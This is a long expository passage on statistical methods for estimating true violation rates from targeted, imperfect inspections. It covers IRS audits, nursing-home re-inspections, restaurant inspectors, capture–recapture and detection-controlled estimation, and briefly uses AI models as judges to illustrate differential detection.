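The assumption about districts matters much more. When Beręsewicz and Nikulin allow district to affect violation too, the estimate rises from 5.7% to 34%. They defend their use of district by noting that the estimate is the same whether district appears in both equations or only in the violation equation, but that estimate is 34%, so the agreement doesn't support 5.7%. The version with district in both equations also fits much better by the measure they used to choose the copula.

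The 5.7% estimate is therefore valid only if Poland's 380 districts differ in how inspectors choose companies but informal work is equally common in all of them, after accounting for industry, company size and unemployment. That seems unlikely. The 34% estimate isn't trustworthy either, because once district is in both equations, the model has little information left to separate selection from violation. Surveys cannot settle the matter. One found that 4.5% of Polish workers had no written contract, but a company counts as a violator if even one of its workers is informal, so the share of companies in violation could be much higher.

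### The IRS estimate for small corporations

The IRS faces the same difficulty with corporations that have under $10 million in assets. It has no random audit program covering all of them. For tax years 2014 to 2016, it audited only about 0.4% to 0.5% of their roughly 1.7 million returns a year. Risler and colleagues compare three estimates of the tax these corporations failed to report.

The simplest method is to multiply the average extra tax that auditors recommended per return in each asset class by the number of returns in the class, which gives $35.9 billion a year. Another method uses the reporting rate, the share of its true tax that a corporation reports. Analysts calculate the rate for audited corporations in each class and apply it to the tax that the whole class reported, which gives $6.4 billion. The IRS adopted an estimate of $14.1 billion, which came from a statistical model.

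Risler and colleagues use two corporations to explain how the same audits can give both $35.9 billion and $6.4 billion. Corporation A reported $5,000 of the $10,000 in tax it owed, and corporation B reported $30,000 of $50,000. B reported a larger share of its tax (60% against 50%) but underreported by four times as much money, so an agency that wants revenue will audit B.

Suppose an asset class has nine corporations like A and one like B, and the IRS audits only B. The true gap is 9 × $5,000 + $20,000 = $65,000. The average-adjustment method multiplies B's $20,000 by ten and gets $200,000. The reporting-rate method divides the $75,000 that the ten corporations reported by B's reporting rate of 60%, which gives $125,000 owed and a gap of $50,000. Average adjustment overestimates the gap because audited corporations underreport more dollars than the rest, but the reporting-rate method underestimates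 it because audited corporations report a larger share of their tax.

Erard developed the method behind the $14.1 billion. It consists of five equations, which analysts estimate together:

1. the chance that the IRS audits a return
2. the chance that an audit finds underreported tax
3. the amount underreported, if any
4. the chance that an audit finds overreported tax
5. the amount overreported, if any

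The IRS used a model based on corporate audits for tax years 2009 to 2016 and a sample of filed returns to predict what other corporations owe. It left out of the model any audits that it thought reflected unusual circumstances, which were about half of the audits for 2014 to 2016. The results of those audits still count toward the total.

In an earlier study of estate tax, Erard allowed the unrecorded factors that affect audit selection to correlate with those that affect underreporting, as Heckman's method requires. For returns filed in 1992, auditors recommended an average of about $54,700 in extra tax per audited return, while the model's estimated average for all returns was $25,600. Audited returns made up 17% of all returns and accounted for 34% of the estimated tax gap, which is at least consistent with auditors choosing returns well.

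The IRS tried the same approach for small corporations, but it did not work. The correlations involving the amount underreported were mostly indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between being audited and underreporting was unstable and sometimes drifted toward −1. Taken literally, a value near −1 means that the returns the IRS did not audit were much more likely to contain underreported tax than similar-looking returns that it did audit. The resulting tax gap estimates were implausibly large, and the estimation did not appear to converge. The analysts therefore set all the correlations to zero.

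With the correlations at zero, the five equations correct only for recorded traits, so they depend on the same assumption as reweighting. If examiners use unrecorded knowledge to select returns with more noncompliance, the $14.1 billion estimate is too high.

There is some evidence that selection depends on more than the recorded traits. The audits behind the $14.1 billion estimate include some from a random study for tax year 2010, which covered corporations with less than $250,000 in assets on their balance sheets. Without those random audits, the estimate rises by 30%, to $18.4 billion. If recorded traits accounted for selection, random and targeted audits of corporations with similar traits would find similar amounts, and dropping the random ones should not raise the estimate that much. Risler and colleagues do not explain the rise, but the likely reason is that the random audits include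 ordinary corporations that no examiner had reason to suspect. Without them, the model estimates how ordinary corporations behave from those that the IRS found suspicious.

The random study covered only one year and one asset class, and that class accounts for about a third of the estimated gap. Random audits of the other classes might well have lowered the estimate further. The estimate also depends on the choice of years. Using only the 2014 to 2016 audits, with no random ones, gives $13.0 billion.

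The model probably removed a good deal of selection bias, and Risler and colleagues take the drop from $35.9 billion to $14.1 billion as evidence that it did. But a model that corrected far too little or far too much could also have produced a large drop. The IRS doesn't use a selection model for corporations with $10 million or more in assets, because it audits too few of them and they differ too much from one another.

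Erard suggested using an occasional random study to correct estimates from targeted audits in other years. In a year with a random study, the agency also runs its selection model on the targeted audits. Suppose the random study finds a prevalence of 10% and the model estimates 14%. If the model estimates 15.4% the following year, the agency multiplies that by 10/14 and publishes 11%. This works as long as the model's estimates are off by the same proportion each year. A new targeting system would change which returns get audited, and the old ratio might no longer apply.

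### Mixing targeted and random inspections

An agency that sets each firm's chance of inspection in advance doesn't have to estimate those chances afterwards, and they need not be equal. Suppose a risk score puts 1,000 firms, 400 of them violators, in a high-risk group and 9,000 firms, 600 of them violators, in a low-risk group. The agency inspects 275 firms chosen at random from the high-risk group and 225 from the low-risk group. On average it finds 110 violators in the first group and 15 in the second, which is 25% of the firms inspected. Weighting each violator found by one over its chance of inspection (27.5% in the first group and 2.5% in the second) gives 400 + 600 = 1,000 violators, or 10% of all firms.

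This design catches 125 violators, compared with 50 if all 500 inspections were purely random and 200 if all 500 went to the high-risk group. The estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, only slightly worse than the 1.3 points for a purely random sample. Most of that error comes from the low-risk group, where each violator found represents 40 firms. Moving more inspections to the high-risk group would catch more violators, but each one found in the low-risk group would then represent more firms, making the estimate noisier.

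Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested designs like this on IRS data. They treated the results of random audits for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the true average of underreported tax, apart from anything the auditors had missed. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns to audit from more than 10,000. It received the results after a delay, updated its predictions of underreported tax, and estimated the population average.

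| How the program chose returns | Underreported tax found | Audits that found under $200 | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted amounts, plus some random picks | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random within risk groups, favouring high risk | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

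Selecting audits at random within risk groups found more than three times as much underreported tax as purely random audits. The estimate had almost no bias, meaning that its average over 20 runs was very close to the truth. A version that found slightly more tax, $41.5 million, had a standard deviation of 31% between runs.

Henderson and colleagues favour the risk-group design because weighting by known chances of selection guarantees an unbiased estimate, which the IRS prefers as a matter of policy. But with a spread of 24.5%, any single estimate could easily be off by a quarter. Combining bias and spread as a root mean square gives a typical error of about 25% for that design, 15% for purely random audits, and 10% for auditing the highest predicted amounts plus some random picks. The last design did best because it estimated the population average from its predictive model, which reuses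 information from earlier years. Its drawback is that, outside a simulation, an agency would need a separate random sample to find out how large the bias is.

### Extrapolating from inspectors who choose differently

Where the agency did not set the chances of inspection, differences between inspectors can sometimes be used instead to estimate the rate for the whole population. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, had to estimate what share of defendants in New York City would miss a court date or get arrested again if judges released everyone before trial. They could observe this only for the defendants judges released, about 73% of the total. Judges tend to release safer defendants, so the observed rate is too low, whereas targeted inspection makes the observed rate of noncompliance too high.

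The city assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so judges who work in the same courtroom at similar times see similar defendants. Some of the 268 judges release many more people than others, and the defendants they release have higher rates of misconduct. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fitted a curve, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. For white defendants, the estimate was 33.8% with a straight line, 31.9% with a quadratic and 34.6% with a more flexible curve. For Black defendants, the three estimates were 40.0%, 39.4% and 43.6%. Among defendants whom judges released, the rates were about 27% for white defendants and 33% for Black defendants.

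The shape of the curve changed these estimates by only a few points because several judges released over 90% of defendants, which left little to extrapolate. Inspection agencies usually inspect only a small share of firms, so they have to extrapolate much further. The two regional offices in the earlier example inspected 5% and 20% of their firms and found violations at 40% and 25% of those they visited. A straight line through these two points falls to zero when an office inspects 45% of its firms and reaches −55% when it inspects all of them. The true relationship must flatten out somewhere, but the data don't show where. Many agencies also assign inspectors by region, so two inspectors' firms may differ for reasons unrelated to how the inspectors choose which ones to visit.

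### Bounds

An analyst who doesn't believe any of these assumptions can still calculate the lowest and highest prevalence consistent with the data. In the running example, the agency found 120 violators among the 500 firms it inspected. Assuming perfect detection, prevalence would be 1.2% (120/10,000) if the other 9,500 firms all comply and 96.2% (9,620/10,000) if they all violate. The width of this range equals the share of firms the agency did not inspect, so doubling inspections to 1,000 would narrow it only from 95 percentage points to 90.

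Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, worked on the same problem early in the pandemic, when health services tested few people, mostly those with symptoms, with tests that missed some infections. They added one weak assumption, that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. The equivalent for inspections is that uninspected firms violate the rules no more often than inspected ones, which should be true if targeting works at all.

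| What the analyst assumes | Lowest prevalence | Highest prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection, nothing about uninspected firms | 1.2% | 96.2% |
| Detection of at least 60%, nothing about uninspected firms | 1.2% | 97.0% |
| Perfect detection, uninspected firms no worse than inspected ones | 1.2% | 24% |
| Detection of at least 60%, uninspected firms no worse than inspected ones | 1.2% | 40% |

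If inspectors catch only 60% of violators, the 120 they caught imply 200 among the 500 inspected firms, or 40%. When the analyst assumes nothing about the uninspected firms, correcting for imperfect detection has little effect on the population estimate, because it adds only the 80 violators inspectors missed. The correction has a much larger effect if the analyst assumes that uninspected firms violate at no more than the rate among inspected firms, because it raises that ceiling from 24% to 40%.

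Manski and Molinari's own results show the same effect. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by April 6, 2020. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected, and found that the infection rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 51.7%, with most of the upper figure due to the assumed 40%.

The assumption that uninspected firms are no worse than inspected ones can also fail, and it may hold for one measure of noncompliance but not another. Among small US corporations, those the IRS audits seem to underreport more dollars than the rest but a smaller share of their tax. A ceiling estimated from audit results would then be valid for dollars but too low for the share of tax underreported. Firms missing from the agency's list are another risk, since some may be hiding.

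Differences between offices can narrow the range further. The better-staffed office found 500 violators in 2,000 inspections, with a violation rate of 20% in the last 1,500. If the 8,000 firms it did not inspect violate at no more than that rate, at most 1,600 of them are violating. Prevalence is then between 5% and 21%, and the analyst has not had to guess the shape of a curve. Arnold and colleagues do something similar with lenient judges. Using judges who release 90% of defendants instead of 80% halves the width of their bounds on misconduct.

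Analysts can also combine bounds with informed guesses. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct*, studied US public companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had cited for misconduct. Their data cover 6,641 profitable companies from 2004 to 2010, a total of 25,889 company-years, and the SEC issued citations for about 0.5% of them. If the SEC never cites an innocent company, then for any type of company

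P(misconduct) = P(cited) / P(cited | misconduct)

The data give the numerator, but they show only that the denominator, the chance that misconduct comes to light, is at least as large. From the data alone, prevalence could be anything from 0.5% to 100%.

Hahn and colleagues estimated the numerator with a flexible statistical model and chose the denominator by judgement. They set the average chance of discovery at 30%, and made it about six times higher for the companies with the most press coverage than for those with none. They roughly doubled it in industries where whistleblowers can earn a share of any penalty. They also put a soft cap on each company's probability of misbehaving, centred on either 40% or 80%. They ran eight versions with different settings, and estimated prevalence was no higher than 15% in any of them.

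Dividing 0.5% by 30% gives a prevalence of 1.7%. The estimate can be much higher because the chance of discovery varies. If a type of company has only a 3% chance of discovery, each citation represents about 33 cases of misconduct.

The citations are equally consistent with cash-rich companies being more honest and with their being better at hiding misconduct. Companies with more cash appear less likely to misbehave if we assume that cash does not affect the chance of discovery, but more likely if we assume that it makes misconduct easier to conceal.

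Hahn and colleagues also compared their method with a rival model that produces a single estimate, using simulated data with known answers. The rival was more accurate when its assumptions were correct. When it assumed straight-line relationships but the true ones were curved, it was badly wrong, while their method still came reasonably close. In both tests, though, they gave their method the correct chances of discovery, and they acknowledge that incorrect ones could have made its results badly wrong.

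The 15% ceiling agrees with an estimate of 4.74% to 15% by Dyck and colleagues, who used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which other auditors re-examined its clients' books. Hahn and colleagues caution that any two studies with similar assumptions about discovery will reach similar answers, because the data contain so little information. They chose their own 30% figure rather than measuring it. At 15%, the simple calculation would give 3.3% instead of 1.7% from the same citations.

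## How often inspectors miss violations

So far the running example has assumed that inspectors find 60% of violations. An agency can't work out this figure from its own inspection results, because its records count missed violations as compliance. If random inspections give a published rate of 6%, prevalence could be 10% with a detection rate of 60%, or 20% with a detection rate of 30%. To tell these apart, someone has to check how many violations the inspectors miss.

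### Why inspectors miss violations

Some violations are hard to recognise. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Nursing Homes* (2008) that state inspectors sometimes understated serious problems because they missed violations. They most often missed poor care, such as failures to feed residents properly or to prevent pressure sores. GAO suggested that some inspectors lacked investigative skills or had trouble drawing conclusions from the information they collected.

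Inspectors also get tired. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) found that Florida restaurant inspectors reported fewer violations as the day went on.

Other violations fall outside the scope of the visit. An inspector who comes about an overtime complaint may never look at the fire exits. Firms hide some violations, and these are hardest to find when nobody else keeps a record. A tax auditor can check wages against the employer's report but often has nothing to check cash income against. The IRS used a matching study for 1976 to estimate how much income auditors miss when they have no such report to check against.

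Finally, an inspector may notice a violation and choose not to record it. The inspection record is then the same as if the inspector had missed it, so Jin and Lee treat the two cases as equivalent.

The detection rate also depends on whether we count violations or firms. An inspector who has a 60% chance of finding each violation, independently of the others, will find at least one at 94% of the firms that have three (1 − 0.4³). Most of the violating firms that inspectors miss will have only one or two violations.

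### Planted violations and repeat inspections

An agency can plant violations and see how many its inspectors find. Suppose it puts 40 trucks with known faults through ordinary inspections, and inspectors find the faults in 24 of them. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. The agency can also measure specificity by sending through trucks it knows are sound. But planted faults may be easier to find than faults hidden by an operator with years of practice. An agency also cannot ethically plant some violations, such as neglect of a nursing-home resident.

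Alternatively, more expert inspectors can re-inspect the same sites. State agencies inspect US nursing homes on behalf of the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Federal inspectors then independently re-inspect a few of the same homes and compare their findings with the state's.

From 2002 to 2007, these re-inspections found that state inspectors had missed at least one serious deficiency in 15% of the inspections checked, the trade publication McKnight's reported. The figure was 25% or more in nine states, while federal inspectors found no missed serious deficiencies in seven others. About 70% of re-inspections found that the state had missed at least one deficiency at the lowest level GAO counted, which covers those with the potential for more than minimal harm. The most recent national figure appears to be GAO's 74.8% for fiscal year 2008.

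None of these percentages is the share of deficiencies that inspectors missed. A home counts toward the 70% figure if inspectors missed even one deficiency there. KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026) counts about 137,000 deficiencies from the latest inspections of roughly 14,600 homes, or about nine per home. If inspectors had an 87% chance of finding each of nine deficiencies at a home, they would miss at least one at 71% of homes.

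The 15% figure could, however, reflect very poor detection, because many homes have no serious deficiency to miss. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) found that the share of homes where state inspectors cited serious deficiencies ranged from about 6% in one state to about 54% in another. If inspectors in each of those states missed serious deficiencies at another 15% of all homes, they would have caught 6 of every 21 homes with serious deficiencies (29%) in the first state and 54 of every 69 (78%) in the second.

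States still differ widely in how often they cite actual harm to nursing home residents. In the results CMS used to set its scoring thresholds for fiscal 2026, a state at the 10th percentile cited actual harm in 3.0% of its routine inspections, and a state at the 90th percentile in 23.7%. Nursing homes may be that much worse in some states, but differences in how inspectors work could also explain a good part of the gap. CMS combines several such figures into a score and requires states that score low to look into the reasons.

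CMS also grades states on something close to a detection rate. It takes the deficiencies with the potential for more than minimal harm that federal inspectors cited, and expects the state to have cited at least 80% of them at the same severity or higher. (States can also pass on a second measure, which scores each re-inspection as a whole.)

This measure has several weaknesses as an estimate of what state inspectors miss nationally. CMS's *Guidance for Federal Monitoring Surveys (FMS)* (2026) tells regional offices to give priority to homes with signs of noncompliance, so the results may not apply to ordinary homes. The guidance requires at least 180 of these health re-inspections in fiscal 2026, about 1.2% of homes, and in many states the minimum is two. Federal inspectors may arrive up to 60 days after the state's visit, and conditions may have changed by then. Under the guidance, they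 can mark a deficiency as one the state "should have cited" only if clear evidence shows it was present during the state's visit, so the measure leaves out any misses they cannot prove.

Federal inspectors can miss violations too. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, notes that some contractors work on both state inspections and federal re-inspections, and warns of potential conflicts of interest. Even without a conflict, inspectors with the same employer and training may miss the same violations.

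### Two inspectors at the same firms

Comparing two inspectors' findings can show how much each of them misses, even if neither is an expert. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose A and B each inspect the same 200 firms without knowing what the other found. A finds 24 violators, B finds 16, and 12 firms are on both lists.

B's 16 violators serve as a test of A, who caught 12 of them, or 75%. If A catches 75% of all violators, then A's 24 imply a total of 24/0.75 = 32. The usual way to write this is

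number of violators = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 24 × 16 / 12 = 32

The estimate of 32 violating firms, which has a standard error of about three, puts prevalence at 16%. B caught 12 of the 24 violators that A found, so B's detection rate is 50%. Together the inspectors found 28 violators, which leaves an estimated four that both missed. A caught 12 of the 16 violators that B found, and CMS's 80% measure uses the same ratio, with state inspectors as A and federal inspectors as B.

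The method assumes that A is just as likely to catch the violators B found as the ones B missed. That assumption fails if some violations are hard for everyone to see. Suppose there are 40 violators, 20 obvious and 20 hidden, and each inspector finds 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the hidden ones. Each inspector finds 18 + 6 = 24. On average, both find 16.2 of the obvious violators (20 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 1.8 of the hidden ones (20 × 0.3 × 0.3), a total of 18. The estimate is 24 × 24 / 18 = 32 violators, eight too few. Each inspector's estimated detection rate is 75%, but the true rate is 60%.

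If the agency can tell the obvious violations from the hidden ones, it can estimate each group separately and get the right total of 40. The estimate will still leave out any violations that neither inspector could ever find.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. In the original example, suppose both inspectors would have caught 12 of the same firms, but 3 of those firms fix their violations after A's visit. B then finds 13 violators, 9 of them on A's list, and the estimate rises to 35. Wrongly citing compliant firms also raises the estimate, because those firms lengthen A's list but mostly don't appear on B's.

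Sometimes inspectors report how many violations they found at each site but not which ones, so nobody can count the overlap. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that the counts alone can be enough. If a site has unusually many violations, both inspectors will tend to find more there, so their counts rise and fall together. The covariance of the counts measures how strongly they do so, and it can stand in for the overlap:

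average violations per site = (A's average count × B's average count) / covariance of their counts

Suppose sites average 10 violations, and A finds 40% of them while B finds 70%. Their average counts are 4 and 7, and the covariance of their counts is 2.8, so the estimate is 4 × 7 / 2.8 = 10. The method needs a lot of data. In Gadrich and Katriel's simulations of this case, the estimate had a standard deviation of 2.5 with 100 sites and 1.0 with 500. A more complicated maximum-likelihood method was more precise.

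The formula assumes that violations follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. That is reasonable for random factory defects but less so for violations, because some firms are much worse run than others. If the variance of violations across sites is twice the mean, the covariance doubles, and the estimate falls from 10 violations per site to 5. B's estimated detection rate is then 140%, which is impossible, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong. In Jin and Lee's restaurant data, inspections found 7.9 violations on average with a standard deviation of 7.16, so the variance was more than six times the mean.

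### Correcting the published rate

An analyst who has estimates of sensitivity and specificity can use them to correct a violation rate. Write a for the apparent rate, the share of inspected firms at which inspectors report a violation. As before, v is the true rate among those firms, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. Solving the earlier equation for v takes two steps:

a = v·s + (1 − v)(1 − c)

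a = v(s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

v = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The last line is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. In words,

prevalence = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, random inspections find violations at 6% of firms. With 60% sensitivity and no false alarms, the corrected rate is 0.06/0.6 = 10%, which matches the true prevalence. If specificity is 97% instead of 100%, the same 6% gives a corrected rate of 5.3%. The formula does not correct for selection, so applying it to the 24% from targeted inspections gives 0.24/0.6 = 40%, which is the violation rate among the inspected firms, not the prevalence among all firms.

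The formula gives no answer when sensitivity equals one minus specificity, because the denominator is then zero. An inspector who cites 30% of violating firms and 30% of compliant ones will report 30% whatever the true rate. The formula can also give a negative rate. This happens, for example, if inspectors report violations at 2% of firms and specificity is assumed to be 97%, because false alarms alone should have produced about 3%. A negative rate can occur by chance in a small sample. Otherwise, at least one of the error rates is wrong for these inspections.

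A more common problem is an estimate that looks reasonable but uses error rates from a different population. Edwards and colleagues stress that sensitivity and specificity must carry over from the validation study to the population of interest. For example, a detection rate measured with faults planted in trucks may not apply to trucks whose owners are hiding faults.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 500 random inspections, the 6% rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Dividing by the 60% detection rate raises this to 1.8 points. If the detection rate was estimated from only 40 planted violations, the standard error of the corrected rate is 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval around 10% runs from about 6% to 14%.

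### Inspectors who know the firm

Using one detection rate for a whole agency assumes that the average rate is the same across different sets of inspections. Jin and Lee's study shows how much the rate can depend on whether the inspector has visited before. Their data cover 426,831 unannounced inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors, up to March 2010. The inspector was new to the restaurant in 27% of these inspections.

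New inspectors reported 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than returning inspectors. Some of this gap could reflect differences between inspectors or restaurants, so Jin and Lee compared inspections of the same restaurant and allowed for how strict each inspector generally was. A new inspector still reported 17.5% more critical violations and 12.7% more non-critical violations than a returning inspector on a second visit.

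This would mislead if the state sent new inspectors to restaurants that were getting worse. Jin and Lee found that a restaurant's previous results had little effect on whether it got a new inspector, while retirements and hiring in the area mattered more. Their results were broadly similar when they used only inspector changes that retirement and hiring could explain.

New inspectors find 17.5% more critical violations than returning inspectors. If a restaurant is equally dirty whichever inspector visits, a returning inspector finds at most 85% of the critical violations present (1/1.175). The true figure could be far lower, because new inspectors also miss violations and the study has no separate measure of how many there were.

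Reported violations fell by roughly another 1% to 2% with each visit by the same inspector. Restaurants might have been getting cleaner, or inspectors less thorough. Jin and Lee lean toward the second explanation, because reported violations rose more under a new inspector when the previous one had been visiting longer. They found little evidence that restaurants had cleaned up just to suit the previous inspector. Bribery also seems an unlikely explanation, since only 1.6% of inspections led to a fine, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount.

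### Comparing groups

Missed violations would matter less if they affected everyone equally. When there are no false alarms,

ratio of published rates = ratio of true rates × ratio of detection rates

If inspectors find 60% of violations in each of two groups, a group that violates twice as often as the other will also have twice the published rate. But the difference in percentage points will shrink. If the true rates are 20% and 10%, the published rates will be 12% and 6%.

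When inspectors detect violations at different rates in two groups, the published figures can hide a real difference in compliance or show one that doesn't exist. Suppose 14% of plants in poor areas and 10% of plants in rich areas are violating, and inspectors catch 50% of the violators in poor areas and 70% in rich ones. The published rate is 7% in both. An analyst can recover the true rates by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to each group separately, but needs a detection rate for each group.

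False alarms distort the ratio between two groups' violation rates even if inspectors are equally accurate everywhere. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 5%, and inspections have 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The published rates would then be 8.7% and 5.9%, so the first group would appear to violate about 1.5 times as often as the second, rather than twice as often.

Konisky and Reenock, in *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice*, looked for unequal detection of violations under the US Clean Air Act. For about 40,000 facilities a year from 2001 to 2004, they examined whether states listed each one as a high-priority violator. They expected inspectors to miss more violations in poor and minority communities, where residents have fewer resources to notice and protest them. They also expected this disparity to be larger where senior managers had to approve enforcement, because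 outsiders judge managers by the compliance rates their agencies report.

One study used detection-controlled estimation, which estimates violation and detection together from ordinary records. It found that facilities in poorer and more Hispanic areas were more likely to be violating and, if they were, less likely to be listed as violators. It found neither effect for African American communities. One explanation the researchers offer is that the environmental justice movement was already well established in those communities, so firms and regulators expected complaints.

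Konisky and Reenock estimated how many more violators would go undetected if the Hispanic share of the population rose by ten percentage points around some 6,900 facilities where such a rise was plausible. The increase would be about 150 if those areas had no organised environmental justice groups, but about 50 if such groups were strong. It would be nearly 140 where senior managers approved enforcement, and about 80 where field officers did.

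I trust the direction of these results more than their size. In the model, Hispanic share has effects of equal size and opposite sign on violation (0.0069) and detection (−0.0069), and the same is nearly true of social class. Because the data contain only detected violations, a model may have trouble distinguishing a rise in violations combined with a fall in detection from no change in either. To separate these cases, Konisky and Reenock rely partly on the assumption that who approves enforcement affects detection but not whether firms comply.

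Two inspectors with the same overall detection rate can still disagree about how groups compare. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two AI models judge 21,708 answers by other AI models, mostly about politically sensitive images, and flag those that promoted the Chinese government's official account. In a sample of 200 answers, one judge caught 44% and the other 46% of those that a majority of three human experts had flagged.

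Yang and colleagues argue that these misses largely cancel when they compare groups using odds ratios. Yet according to one judge, models from China promoted the official account 3.2 times as often as other models, while according to the other, they did so 1.6 times as often. Both judges assessed the same answers, so at least one judge's detection rate or false-alarm rate must have differed between the two groups of models.

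### Comparing years

Trends have the same problem, because agencies change how they inspect. Suppose prevalence falls from 10% to 8% while better training raises the detection rate from 50% to 75%. The published violation rate from random inspections rises from 5% to 6%, so compliance appears to worsen even though it has improved. Rotating inspectors in Florida could have a similar effect. Jin and Lee simulated assigning inspectors at random within each district, so over 80% of inspections went to someone new to the restaurant. Detected violations rose by 11% to 18% in the simulation, depending on the type of violation.

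A falling rate can likewise mean that inspectors are missing more. In its 2005 report, GAO looked at five large states where citations for serious nursing-home deficiencies had declined significantly. In 8% to 33% of their re-inspections there, federal inspectors found serious deficiencies that state inspectors had missed. Care may still have improved in those states, but the decline in citations is weak evidence of it.

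To separate changes in noncompliance from changes in detection, an agency has to measure detection the same way every year. In the example above, dividing the observed violation rates of 5% and 6% by the detection rates of 0.5 and 0.75 shows that actual noncompliance fell from 10% to 8%. CMS has not measured detection consistently for nursing homes. It changed its re-inspection measure, ran into problems with it and did not score states on it for fiscal 2023. It later reintroduced an updated version, so a state's scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

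## Detection-controlled estimation

Planted violations and repeat inspections cost money, and many agencies have only records of who inspected which firm and what the inspector found. Detection-controlled estimation (DCE) uses differences between inspectors in those records to estimate how likely they are to detect violations. If one inspector consistently finds more violations than a colleague at similar firms, the colleague is probably missing some.

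The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed the method in papers published from 1989 to 1991. Konisky and Reenock note that researchers have applied it to taxes, pollution, workplace safety, and food and drug regulation. According to Risler and colleagues, the IRS has used it to account for income that its random audits missed, starting with its estimates for tax year 2001.

### Two explanations for a clean inspection

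When an inspector reports no violation, either the firm is complying or the inspector missed something. The model in Feinstein (1990), *Detection Controlled Estimation*, allows for both. Here v is the chance that one particular firm is violating, and s is one particular inspector's detection rate. If inspectors never raise false alarms,

P(violation found) = v·s

P(no violation found) = (1 − v) + v(1 − s) = 1 − v·s

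If a firm has a 20% chance of violating and an inspector detects 60% of violations, an inspection has a 12% chance of finding a violation. The other 88% consists of an 80% chance that the firm complies and an 8% chance that the inspector misses a violation. A firm with a clean inspection therefore still has about a 9% chance (8/88) of being in violation. An ordinary regression on inspection results would treat that chance as zero.

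In DCE, v and s vary from case to case. The probit version uses one formula for each:

v = Φ(effects of the firm's traits)

s = Φ(effects of the inspector and the circumstances of the inspection)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts any score into a probability. A score of −1 gives 16%, 0 gives 50% and 1 gives 84%. The analyst's software estimates the effects by finding the values that maximize the likelihood, which is the product of v·s for every inspection that found a violation and 1 − v·s for every inspection that did not.

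The basic version assumes that unrecorded influences on violation are independent of unrecorded influences on detection. This assumption can easily fail. For example, unrecorded disorganization in a workshop may make it more likely both that the workshop breaks the rules and that an inspector looks closely. Konisky and Reenock allow for this by replacing v·s with a joint normal probability that includes a correlation between the two sets of influences.

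False alarms can badly bias DCE's estimates. Suppose 8% of firms are violating and two inspectors each catch all of them, but the first also wrongly cites another 4% of firms. The first inspector then reports violations at 12% of firms and the second at 8%. DCE would attribute the difference to violations the second inspector missed and estimate prevalence at 12% or more. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, assumes no false alarms because this agrees with IRS "folklore", but suggests investigating how much the assumption matters. Konisky and Reenock consider false findings extremely rare in their data, which cover only severe violations.

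### Counting violations at nuclear plants

A yes-or-no model discards information when inspectors find several violations on one visit. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, therefore also modelled the number of violations, using data from more than 1,000 Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections.

If a plant's violations follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the inspector finds each one independently with probability s, the number found is also Poisson, with mean λ·s. This product replaces v·s in the yes-or-no model.

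The nuclear study also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. Suppose two plants each had 10 violations at the last inspection. The inspector at the first plant found 8, the inspector at the second found 4, and the plants fixed only those. Each plant then acquires 10 new violations, so the first has 12 and the second has 16. If the next inspectors find half of them, they will report 6 and 8. An analyst who ignored persistence would wrongly conclude that the second plant was acquiring violations faster, when the difference is due to the violations its last inspector missed.

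Feinstein used the models to rank plants by their tendency to violate regulations and to compare inspectors' detection rates. Feinstein also examined how undetected violations related to abnormal occurrences, the Commission's term for incidents that are significant for public health or safety. These incidents are a useful check on the model because they can become known even if inspectors missed the violations that led to them.

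### Relative and absolute detection rates

Suppose an agency randomly assigns 1,000 firms to inspector A and another 1,000 to inspector B. A finds violations at 12% of firms and B at 8%. Random assignment should give the two groups about the same prevalence, so A's detection rate is about 1.5 times B's. (Even with this many inspections, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.15 to 1.96.)

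Prevalence itself could still take many values, including these three:

| Prevalence | A's detection rate | B's detection rate | A finds | B finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 67% | 12% | 8% |
| 16% | 75% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 12% | 8% |

All three rows have the same likelihood because v·s is the same in each. Prevalence could even be 100%, with detection rates of 12% and 8%. It cannot be below 12%, because A's detection rate cannot exceed 100%. Adding inspectors would help only if one of them found violations more often than A, which would raise this minimum.

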